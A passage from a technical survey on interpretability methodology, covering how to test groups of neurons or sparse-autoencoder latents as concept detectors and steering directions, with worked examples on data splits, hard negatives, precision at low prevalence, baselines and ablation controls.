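The small gain on Yelp is unsurprising because each sentence is labeled with its review's rating, regardless of its content. No set of latents could recover the rating from a sentence such as "We arrived at seven."

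How F1 changed with group size (N) depended mostly on how many latents were active. In very sparse SAEs, each latent covered a different part of the concept, so requiring a second one to fire excluded too many real examples and F1 fell immediately. At intermediate sparsity, F1 rose as the added latents removed false matches, then fell as recall dropped. In denser SAEs, the latents were broad and fired together on many inputs, so F1 rose slowly and the best groups were larger. The rank correlation between the average number of active latents and the best group size was between 0.76 and 0.82. No single group size is best, so a researcher has to plot F1 against N for the layer being studied.

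A large gain from grouping doesn't guarantee a high final score. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 real concepts had their best F1 with several latents, but across both kinds of SAE, 12 of the 15 had their best F1 with a single Top-K latent. A Top-K latent can pick out more kinds of region on its own because it fires only when its score is among the K highest, which gives its region extra boundaries and can make it non-convex. Suppose three latents have scores of 1, x + 2 and 2 − x, and the two highest fire. The first latent fires at x = −2 and x = 2 but not at x = 0, so its region has a gap, which is impossible for a ReLU latent. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues more generally that an SAE's design determines the shapes of the regions its latents can have.

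The theorems establish whether suitable latents could exist, but not whether training will produce them. On Imagenette, a support vector machine, which also draws one flat boundary per class, reached an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.752 for the best ReLU groups and 0.897 for the best Top-K groups. The comparison favours the support vector machine, which learned from labels and was scored on its own training data. Even so, it separated the classes almost perfectly, which suggests that the groups were limited mainly by the available latents.

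A group of latents can sometimes make up for a missing one. When Zhang and colleagues left all pictures of tench out of an SAE's training, the best ReLU group, made of latents learned from other classes, still detected tench with an F1 of 0.74, down from 0.87. Nearly everything the group flagged was tench (precision 0.94), but it missed about two-fifths of the tench pictures (recall 0.61).

### From SAE latents to raw neurons

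The effect of adding a unit and the limit on the number of definitions apply to anything that is either on or off, including raw neurons. The separation theorems also apply to ReLU neurons, as long as the geometry refers to the activations they receive from the previous layer, not to pixels. Raising the firing level above zero only moves the flat boundary. RDR's regions are convex too, because a unit is silent on one side of a flat boundary and fires on the other. A strict RDR therefore could not isolate a ring of doors either.

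The pattern does not hold for units with negative outputs, because FCM compares absolute values. Such a unit can fire at both ends of its range but not in the middle.

Gated neurons in language models fit the theory only approximately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a strongly active neuron responds mainly to one direction for positive activations and to another for negative ones, and so splits each neuron by sign. But the region where the activation exceeds a positive level isn't bounded by a single flat side. For example, suppose the activation is SiLU(g) × u and the neuron fires when it exceeds 2. The neuron fires at g = 3, u = 2, with an activation of about 5.7, and at g = −1, u = −10, with about 2.7. Halfway between these points, at g = 1, u = −4, the activation is about −2.9 and the neuron doesn't fire. The convexity argument therefore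 fails here, although a closed gate produces a positive activation this high only when u is unusually large.

The F1 curves are less certain to carry over to raw neurons, since Zhang and colleagues tested only SAEs. Raw neurons are usually active on more inputs than SAE latents, so they may behave more like the denser SAEs, in which larger groups did best. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide some evidence on single neurons by comparing them with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used a few neurons matched or beat those that used a few transcoder units in all eight comparisons.

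Results were different for 1,500 specific two-word phrases. The selected transcoder unit's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the selected neuron's almost never did. The neurons still separated the phrases from other text with a score of 0.988 out of 1, where guessing gives 0.5. So a neuron can respond more strongly to a phrase than to most other text in a test, even if it responds most strongly to something else. The researchers examined these neurons one at a time, so a group might still isolate a phrase that no single neuron does.

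## Testing a detector against labelled examples

A group of units will nearly always fit the examples a researcher used to choose it. Suppose each of a layer's 4,096 units fires at random on half of all pictures, and the researcher looks for a unit that detects doors using ten pictures of doors and ten of walls. About 24 units will by chance classify at least 16 of the 20 pictures correctly, and each will be right only half the time on new pictures.

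### Separate examples for each step

A sound test uses three separate sets of labelled examples. The researcher uses the first to choose the units, the second to choose the detection threshold and options such as group size, and the third only to measure performance.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to whole methods. For each of 113 classification tasks, they trained several kinds of classifier on a language model's activations, picked the best one using validation data, and reported its score on held-out test data. Picking by test score would have favoured the method with the most versions, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

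Information can also leak from one set to another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two precautions. One is to remove duplicate texts, including any test text that also appears in the training data. The other is to choose the units again in each round of five-part cross-validation, using only the four parts of the training data that are used for training in that round. Otherwise the fifth part, which is used to check the result, would already have influenced the choice of units. In a maze, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so all the frames from one run through a floor should go into the same set.

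A researcher with only a few positive examples may have none to spare for tuning the detector's settings. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) therefore fixed the settings in advance when they trained probes to recognise spam and dishonest answers from as few as one positive example (*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*). They reported recall at the threshold where the probe classifies 1% of negatives as positive. A researcher can find this threshold using only negatives, which are usually plentiful.

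Their results also suggest that ignoring negatives makes FCM less effective. With one to ten examples of spam, training on 1,750 negatives instead of as many negatives as positives raised recall by an average of 9.3 percentage points for the five best probes. For dishonest answers, the gain was 3.4 points. But when they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives lowered recall by 3.1 points, so the probes had probably learned something specific to the emails.

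### Negatives that resemble the concept

If all the negative examples show open countryside, a detector for "indoors" will pass as a detector for "door". A better test includes hard negatives, which lack the concept but share its usual surroundings. For doors, these would be pictures of the same rooms in the same light without a door, and pictures of windows and archways.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built hard negatives for 500 concepts in text. They had a language model find words related to each concept that also have an unrelated meaning, then write passages using the unrelated meaning. For a concept such as riverbanks, the passage could be about a bank that lends money. The training data contained no hard negatives, so the detectors couldn't learn to reject them specifically.

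The positive examples can be misleading too. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes accent probes that used recordings of only one Welsh speaker and one New Zealand speaker. A probe could score well by recognising the speaker's voice instead of the accent. Testing on a second Welsh speaker would reveal this, but splitting one speaker's recordings into training and test sets would not. The equivalent for doors is to define the concept using some of the game's visual styles and test it on the others.

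Kantamneni and colleagues ran eight such tests. For example, they changed the language of the text or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes trained on SAE latents often performed worse on the changed text than probes trained directly on the network's activations.

### How much a score varies by chance

A detector that finds 16 of 20 doors has a recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%. Finding 160 of 200 doors narrows the interval to 74–85%. Low false positive rates take even more data to establish. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 walls could still have a false positive rate of 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 walls without a false alarm.

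These intervals describe one finished detector and leave out the variation between sets of examples. Clay and colleagues averaged over that variation in their 100 Obstacle Tower runs. A researcher should therefore report both the average and the spread of such runs.

Comparing two detectors on the same inputs allows a more sensitive test. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the inputs that exactly one detector gets right. Suppose that, out of 500 sentences, detector A alone is right on 30 and detector B alone is right on 15. A is 3 percentage points more accurate. If the detectors were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. That would usually count as significant, but the study corrects for making twelve such comparisons. Even the most convincing of the twelve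 results must be one that chance would produce less than 0.42% of the time.

Random choices in the test itself also add variation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test in a standard suite five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. One test measures how accurately the single most useful latent classifies text, averaged over five datasets. Two results on this test have to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is likely to be real. On a similar test with 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 is enough. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. On the five-dataset test, a different variant scored highest each time, so training each variant once would not have been enough to identify the best one.

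### Precision when the concept is rare

Precision falls as a concept becomes rarer, yet researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of inputs with and without it. Here is a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, applied to 10,000 inputs:

| | Half have the concept | One in 100 has the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the concept | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct reports | 4,500 | 90 |
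| Inputs without the concept | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Precision | 90% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

In general,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the share of inputs that have the concept. With a recall of 90% and one input in 100 having the concept, a precision of 90% requires a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The 1% level that Tyagi and Heimersheim used is strict by the standards of most tests, but at that level a detector with 80% recall would still have a precision of only 45%.

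Accuracy does not reveal the problem, because it is 90% in both columns, and a detector that never reported the concept would reach 99% in the second. AUROC, the most common score in this field, does not reveal it either. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept gets a higher evidence score than a randomly chosen input without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose 100 inputs have the concept and all score higher than 99% of the 9,900 others. The AUROC is 0.99, but 99 inputs without the concept rank above every input with it. Any threshold low enough to find all 100 has a precision of at most about 50%.

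*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations that combine thousands of known concepts, most of them rare. Linear probes trained on these activations had an average accuracy of 0.9998 and an AUROC of 0.9999, which leave almost no room for improvement, but their average F1 was 0.974. The best sparse autoencoder's F1 peaked at about 0.88.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a unit matches a concept's labels. They took a unit and its best-fitting concept, then either removed half of the concept's labels at random or added as many false labels as there were real ones. A useful score should fall after either change. Only five scores passed: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Accuracy fell in only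 24% of cases when they removed labels and 70% when they added false ones. AUROC usually fell when they removed labels, but in only 59% of cases when they added false ones.

Most of these failures happen because the concept is rare. If a unit fires on exactly the 10 inputs out of 10,000 that have a concept, its accuracy is 100%. Wrongly labelling ten other inputs as having the concept lowers accuracy only to 99.9%, but it lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67. The choice of sample can cause the same problem. Correlation passed on ordinary samples but failed when half the sample consisted of the inputs that activate the unit most. Researchers often sample this way to reduce labelling work.

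Rarity also makes some scores less certain. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give upper limits on the error of each score. With n labelled inputs, of which a share ρ have the concept, the error in AUROC is at most

√( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.027 if half the inputs have the concept, 0.14 if 1% do and 0.43 if 0.1% do. Actual errors are usually smaller than these worst cases, but in simulations with a concept present in 0.1% of inputs, AUROC and recall were also much less certain than precision and intersection over union. Adding thousands of ordinary pictures to the test won't fix this if only ten of the pictures show a door. Accuracy has the smallest errors of all, but since it hardly responds to rare concepts, this isn't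 a reason to use it.

### Baselines that a group has to beat

A recall of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing what simpler methods achieve on the same examples. The easiest check is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of units. Any remaining success is due to luck or to test labels leaking into the procedure. The researcher can also compare the chosen group with random groups whose units fire equally often.

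Random codes can be used to test whether the way of describing the activity affects the score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs but kept an important part at or near its random starting values. In one version, the direction that each latent adds to the rebuilt activity never changed. Classifiers that used a few latents from these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The SAEs for the smaller of their two language models had 73,728 latents, so many latents could match a concept by chance, as Klotz and colleagues found in untrained SAEs. A good score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's own concepts.

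Repeating the evaluation on an untrained network tests whether the trained network learned the concept. Different pictures produce different activations even when the weights are random, so a detector could pick out snowy scenes from an untrained network's activations just because the scenes are bright. If the detector works equally well on the untrained network, its success is due more to the pictures than to the training.

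Comparing the group with the best single unit, chosen using the same examples, shows how much the other units add. In Chanin's runs on 113 datasets, classifiers that used one SAE latent averaged 76.3% accuracy, and those that used five averaged 80.0%. On the suite's original five datasets, accuracy rose more, from 72.2% to 85.2%. Both gains are well above the margins of error.

The remaining baselines use every unit. The difference in means is the average activity on positive examples minus the average on negative ones:

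w = m₊ − m₋,

and the evidence score of a new input x is the sum of its activations multiplied by these weights, Σ wᵢxᵢ. A linear probe computes its score in the same way but with trained weights. AxBench compares both with other methods on two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, using 144 training examples per concept:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
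| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| Main direction of variation among positive examples | 0.652 |

The difference in means takes almost no computation, yet no other method beat it by a significant margin. The score for word counts is a reason for caution about the test, because that classifier has no access to the model's activations. Much of the task must therefore be possible from vocabulary alone, despite the hard negatives.

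The two rows for SAE latents differ by 0.22, although both use the same SAEs. The concepts in AxBench come from published descriptions of latents, and in the lower row the detector for each concept is the latent whose description supplied it. Choosing a latent by its performance on labelled examples worked far better, so the descriptions must often have been poor guides to when the latents fire. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same when Wu and colleagues made the test harder by adding 3,600 negative examples, which left about 1% of the examples positive.

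Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE latents add anything to good baselines. With plenty of balanced training data, a probe on SAE latents did best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but using it in those tasks slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help when training data were scarce or unbalanced, and in a direct comparison they did no better than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong. The researchers had expected a small set of meaningful latents to be most useful in these three conditions.

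Neither comparison included a method based on pairs of units. The difference in means takes only two averages to compute, so anyone who proposes such a method can easily test both on the same examples.

A linear probe is a strong baseline, but pairs of units can separate some inputs that no weighting of single units can. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of stripes. A network can tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart even if their activations lie at the four corners of a square, with the two striped animals at opposite corners. No straight line then separates the striped animals from the plain ones.

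### Classifier weights and activity patterns

A probe's weights are easy to mistake for a list of the units that respond to a concept. Suppose that unit 1 responds to both doors and brightness, while unit 2 responds only to brightness:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright wall | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dark door | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bright door | 3 | 2 | 1 |

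The weights (1, −1) separate doors from walls perfectly. Unit 2's weight is as large in magnitude as unit 1's, but unit 2 doesn't respond specifically to doors, since its average activation is 1 for both doors and walls. The probe subtracts unit 2's activation to cancel the effect of brightness on unit 1. Someone who read the weights as a description of how each unit responds to doors would wrongly conclude that doors suppress unit 2.

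The difference in means is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), which correctly shows that only unit 1 responds to doors. But it makes a worse detector, because it gives the bright wall a score of 2 and the dark door a score of 1. FCM would also have trouble here, because with a firing level of 0.5, the pair 1–2 is active on the bright door and the bright wall but not on the dark door.

The weights and the activity pattern are related by

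a = Σw,

where w is the list of weights, Σ is the table of covariances between units (here not a sum), and a is the covariance of each unit with the probe's score. In the example, the variances of the two units are 1.25 and 1 and their covariance is 1, so a = (1.25 − 1, 1 − 1) = (0.25, 0). This points in the same direction as the difference in means. If the units were uncorrelated and varied equally, the weights and the pattern would have the same direction too, but units in real layers are often correlated.

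The distinction matters for a popular technique that takes a concept's direction, called the *concept activation vector*, from the weights of a linear classifier. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the intuition that this vector points to where more of the concept is present. In the example, adding a door to a picture changes the activity by (1, 0), but the classifier's weights point along (1, −1). Moving the dark wall's activity in that direction gives (1, −1), which none of the pictures produces.

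AxBench offers some indirect evidence that the difference has practical effects. The difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts about equally well. But when Wu and colleagues added each method's direction to the model's activity to make the model write about the concept, the difference in means scored 0.239 out of 2 and the probe scored 0.098. They didn't test whether correlated units caused this gap.

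A probe can therefore detect a concept better than a group of co-active units without better identifying which units respond to that concept. A researcher who wants to detect doors should use the probe, while one who wants to know how the layer responds to doors should look at the activity pattern.

### Why hits alone mislead

Testing the name of a unit or group is much like testing a detector, because a name such as "snowy mountain" is a prediction about which inputs will activate the unit or group. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that finds names automatically. It compares the labelled objects in pictures that do and don't activate a unit, and searches about two million Wikipedia categories for a description that fits only the pictures that do. The researchers then download pictures of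 the proposed concept from Google and check whether they activate the unit. These pictures are imperfectly labelled, and a search for "edifice", for instance, returned a model of watch.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied the method to 64 units in a classifier of scenes. They accepted a name if at least 80% of the new pictures activated the unit, and 32 units passed. Four of them show why this isn't enough:

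| Name of unit | Fires on pictures of the concept | Non-target figure |
|---|---|---|
| Snowy mountain | 95.00% | 52.57% |
| Fence | 98.75% | 77.85% |
| Cars | 97.50% | 72.79% |
| Crosswalk | 81.25% | 23.42% |

Sen Sarma and colleagues define the non-target figure as how often a different unit fires on the same pictures, but their other results suggest that it is how often the named unit fires on pictures of other things. For a second set of pictures, they report each unit's median activation on other concepts. This median is zero for every unit with a non-target figure below 50% and positive for every unit above it, as we would expect if the figure counted the unit's own activations above zero.

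On this reading, the "snowy mountain" unit fires on more than half of the pictures that don't show snowy mountains. If half the pictures in a set showed snowy mountains, 64% of the pictures that activate the unit would show them. If only one picture in 100 showed them, that share would fall below 2%. Counting only hits, we would rank "fence" as the best of the four names and "crosswalk" as the worst. Counting false alarms too puts "crosswalk" ahead of "fence", because the crosswalk unit is 3.5 times as likely to fire on pictures of its concept as on other pictures, while the fence unit is only 1.3 times as likely.

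The researchers also tested whether each unit was more active on its own concept than on others. Three of the 32 failed, including the "cars" unit. The "snowy mountain" unit passed easily, with a median activation of 5.99 on snowy mountains and 0.23 on other pictures. Its name may therefore be reasonable, and the firing level may be too low. Raising the level to 2 or 3 would probably remove many of the false alarms.

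Combining units might also help. Six of the 32 units are named "snowy mountain". If they fired independently, all six would fire together on about 80% of snowy mountains and 2.5% of other pictures, but they probably fire by mistake on some of the same pictures, such as those of clouds or white buildings. The study didn't test them as a group.

### Checking the names of units and groups

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, also test names on new pictures, but they make the pictures with an image generator. They count a unit as firing only if its activation is in the top 1% of its values on ordinary pictures, which avoids the loose firing level of the snowy mountain study. One unit in an image classifier had two candidate names. It fired on 98% of the pictures generated for "curly dense coat" but only 26% of those for "small round beards", so they rejected the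 second name.

Names from this method activated their units 86.3% of the time in the classifier ResNet50, compared with 57.9% for an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. Part of the gain comes from the averaging, because Ji and colleagues discard names that score below the initial average and then average the rest. Without this step, the figure was 72.9%, still clearly higher than CLIP-Dissect's. The generated pictures can also differ from the network's usual inputs. For a network trained on satellite images, the average was 75.5%.

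The test uses only pictures that fit the name, so it can't detect a name that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that fires on pets, tested on two pictures of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on both dogs, so "dog" gets a perfect score. Using only the pictures that activate the unit instead gives a perfect score to "animal", which is too broad. Intersection over union identifies the right name, with scores of 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". To check the name "curly dense coat", we would also need to test whether that unit fires on dogs with long or smooth coats.

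A common test for language models is to have another model read the name given to a unit and predict how active the unit will be on each token. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* by Feldhus and Kopf (2025) reports that in the first large study of this kind, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had names that led to predictions scoring 0.8 or more out of 1. A low score may mean that the name is wrong, that the unit has no simple name, or that the predicting model is bad at the task.

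A unit's name can also depend on which pictures happen to be in the labelled set. To measure this, Yan and colleagues draw a new set of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, and name the unit again. They do this 100 times and report the smallest set of names that covers at least 95 of the results. Fewer names mean a more stable result, so a unit named "dog" 97 times is more stable than one that alternates between "dog", "fur" and "grass". In their experiments on ResNet50, names from Network Dissection, which compares the active area with labelled regions of the picture, were more stable than names from CLIP-Dissect. A stable name can still be wrong, because every round draws on the same pictures. If all the dogs in the original set are standing on grass, a unit that responds to grass could be called "dog" every time.

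## Testing whether the network uses the group

Labelled examples can show that a group of units is active when a picture contains a door, but not that this activity affects what the network does next. Suppose two units in the maze network's last hidden layer both output 1 whenever there is a door and 0 otherwise. The agent would still act the same without them if the score for "move forward" added one unit's activation and subtracted the other's with equal weight, and no other action depended on them.

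Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that the information encoded in neurons differs from the information the model uses. Xu (2026) points out in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* that components can be active together because something earlier in the network drives them all, even if they add little to the output. They can also add a shared signal that later layers cancel. To find out whether a group matters, researchers have to change its activity and measure the effect on the output.

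### Silencing, setting and amplifying

Silencing a group means replacing its activations with zero, or with their averages, on inputs that contain the concept. If the agent then stops going through doors, its behaviour depended on the group's activity on those inputs. The usual control silences random groups of the same size, but this is too weak a test in a sparse layer. If eight of 256 units fire per frame, a random group of eight contains only 0.25 active units on average, so silencing it changes almost nothing. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes a stricter control, which uses the ten units most similar to the target in average activation and in the size of their effect on the layer. The researcher should also check unrelated behaviour. If the agent can no longer pick up keys either, the damage isn't specific to doors.

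Zero is not always a neutral value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place any replacement value v on a scale defined by two matched inputs, such as a true statement and a false version of it:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the unit's two activations and Δ is its activation on the other input minus its activation on this one. Normal activity has λ = 1, a value that removes the difference between the inputs has λ = 0, and the other input's activity has λ = −1. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero gives λ = 2(3 − 0)/(−4) = −1.5. "Silencing" this neuron pushes it further than a false statement would.

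Xu used the Ising method of Bhalla and colleagues to find groups of attention heads that activate together, then silenced those groups. Attention heads are larger components than single units. In two ordinary language models, silencing the groups did more damage than silencing random sets of heads in all four tests. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the grouping was statistically well above chance, but silencing the group improved the model's predictions. With only five random sets for comparison, silencing a group that does nothing special has a one-in-six chance of doing more damage than silencing any of them. In one of the four successful tests, the model also got only 1% of answers right before any heads were silenced, so its performance had little room to fall.

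Setting a group to its concept state means taking an input where the concept is absent and giving the group's units the values they usually have when it is present. If the agent then walks towards a blank wall as if it were a door, the group's activity is enough to produce the behaviour. A good control is to set the same units to their state for a different concept, which should produce the behaviour that goes with that concept instead. Setting a random group of the same size to its average values on door pictures tests whether any group of that size would produce the same behaviour.

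Amplifying adds a multiple of the group's weights v to the layer's activity h:

h′ = h + αv.

A larger α changes the output more in almost any direction, so a fair comparison needs interventions of equal strength. Researchers often measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the change, p and p′:

KL = Σ p log(p/p′).

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, changing the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a KL divergence of 0.02, and changing them to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.51. Fluency also needs checking, because a model that writes only "cheese cheese cheese" expresses the concept but produces unusable text.

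The most informative control here is an equally strong push in a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, pushed three language models towards "unknown" while the models answered factual questions. On wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, this raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction. The push towards "unknown" also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers to questions that the models sometimes got right. The random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, which is more in two of the three models.

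### Cheese, cake and cheesecake

Wu and colleagues tested the word groups they had found in Llama 3 8B by population averaging. They set the "cheese" group to its average state at one token of a prompt and let the model continue. The continuation turned towards cheese, and the groups for "cake" and "cheesecake" had similar effects. When they instead set each group to zero, the model could avoid the group's word even when the prompt invited it.

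The evidence consists of sample continuations. Wu and colleagues report no success rate and no comparison with random groups. The samples therefore show that such changes can happen, but not how often they happen or whether they depend on these particular units. In the first version of the paper, Wu and colleagues describe the approach as "an initial proof of concept".

The results could also have simpler explanations. If the group contains most of the units in an early layer, where activity mainly reflects the current token, setting it to its "cheese" state is much like typing "cheese" into the prompt, and any language model would continue the text accordingly. Setting a large group to zero also removes a lot of other information, so the model might stop producing "cheese" because its processing is generally disrupted. Testing small groups in later layers and comparing them with random groups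 would address both problems.

The same paper has a better-controlled experiment on a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one letter at a time and carries a hidden state forward. Wu and colleagues trained it on "words" that included ABCD and JKLMN, then on the new word ABCDLMN. During the second stage, they replaced the network's hidden state after D with the state that precedes L in JKLMN. The network predicted the new sequences better than an unaltered copy did. Replacing only the input letter didn't help. Some of the gain was guaranteed because they chose a state that leads to the right next letter, but the control shows that the gain came from changing the hidden state.

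### Steering with SNMF groups

Shafran and colleagues tested their SNMF groups of co-active neurons more systematically, in several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They gave each model the prompt "I think that" and amplified one group while the model wrote a continuation. They adjusted the strength to reach seven target values of KL divergence. They also tried the reversed group at each strength, because some groups suppress their concept instead of promoting it. They generated eight continuations per setting, or 2 × 7 × 8 = 112 per group.

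GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (c) and from 0 to 2 for fluency (f). The main result combines them as a harmonic mean,

2cf / (c + f),

which is low if either score is low. Scores of 1 and 1 give 1, while scores of 2 and 0.2 give only 0.36. As a check on the language model's judgement, the researchers compared its scores with human ratings of 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8.

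SNMF groups scored higher than SAE latents in every layer tested, whether the SAEs were large public ones or small ones trained on the same sentences as SNMF. SNMF groups also often matched or beat the difference in means, even though that method was given 72 sentences that expressed each concept and 72 that didn't. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the difference in means picks up unrelated content from the positive sentences, especially in early layers.

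The effects were modest in absolute terms. In Llama, the average combined score was 0.10 in the first layer and 0.45 in layer 23, the best of the five layers tested. The standard deviation in layer 23 was 0.32, so some groups steered far better than others. Steering in early layers often gave high concept scores but poor fluency, because a change made there passes through all the later layers.

Matching the KL divergence makes the comparison between methods reasonably fair. Taking each group's best result from 14 settings raises scores by chance. In later layers, where the names came from the tokens each direction promotes, the test partly checks whether amplifying a direction promotes those same tokens. Both effects apply to every method, so they change the size of the scores more than their ranking. Testing a random direction would have shown how much of the score comes from steering in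 any direction at all.

### Shared and exclusive units for weekdays

Shafran and colleagues also examined why groups for related concepts overlap. The SNMF groups for the seven days of the week shared many neurons, and each group also had neurons that the others lacked. They amplified the shared neurons in GPT-2 Large, again with the prompt "I think that", and then amplified each day's exclusive neurons separately. Each time, they measured the change in the logit of each day's name, the score the model converts into a probability. The table gives the results for the exclusive neurons.

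| Exclusive neurons amplified | Change for their own day | Range of changes for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. An increase of 4.7 multiplies a word's odds by about 110 relative to a word whose logit stays the same, and an increase of 6.0 by about 400. Each day's exclusive neurons always raised their own day the most, and they lowered the other days in 40 of 42 cases. Both exceptions involved neighbouring days, with Thursday's neurons raising Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's raising Sunday by 0.7. Tuesday's neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and favoured it mainly by lowering the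 other days by 2.2 to 3.3.

This is good evidence that the overlap between the groups has a function, because the shared and exclusive parts have different effects. But the measurements cover only the names of days. If the shared neurons also raised "January" and "noon", they would stand for time in general instead of weekdays. Amplifying the neurons on one prompt shows only what effects they can have there. Silencing them in sentences such as "The day after Monday is" would test whether the model relies on them.

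### Why detection and steering come apart

A group's effect depends on which later units respond to it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two transcoder latents that were active in similar texts about green and promoted similar tokens. Both were also active when the researchers asked a language model for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first latent changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect, because its strongest connections led to latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

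The researchers then collected ten sets of three to five similar latents, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. They scored the correct latent's position from 0 for first to 1 for last, so guessing would average 0.5. Claude averaged 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each latent, 0.381 when also given a list of the later latents each one was most strongly connected to, and 0.355 when given the tokens each one promotes as well. The connections helped, but the ranking was still poor, and ten sets is a very small sample.

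Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula for how much a small push changes the total probability of a concept's tokens:

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv is the change in every token's logit when the layer's activity moves along v, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors are:

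- capacity, σ(Jv), which is how strongly the output responds to the push at all
- responsiveness, σ(r), which equals √(P(1 − P)) if the concept's tokens have a total probability of P
- alignment, Corr(r, Jv), which is how well the push favours the concept's tokens over others

Responsiveness is 0.03 when P is 0.001 and 0.46 when P is 0.3, so it is hard to promote a word that would be out of place. The formula doesn't include detection accuracy, so a good detector can have almost no effect.

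In experiments with 50 concepts and four language models, low capacity reduced the effect of the push by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, the push could suppress the concept. Shafran and Geva then trained linear probes that could use only high-capacity directions. Steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes had therefore relied partly on directions that help recognise a concept but barely influence the output.

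Sadeghi and Becker examined a different reason for the gap, which is that a detector has to cancel irrelevant variation. They compared a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₊ − m₋),

where Σ is the covariance between units within each class and λ is now a setting that determines how far the direction corrects for it. In the earlier example with doors and brightness, a λ near 0 gives the probe's weights (1, −1), a λ of 1 gives (2, −1), and a very large λ gives the difference in means, (1, 0).

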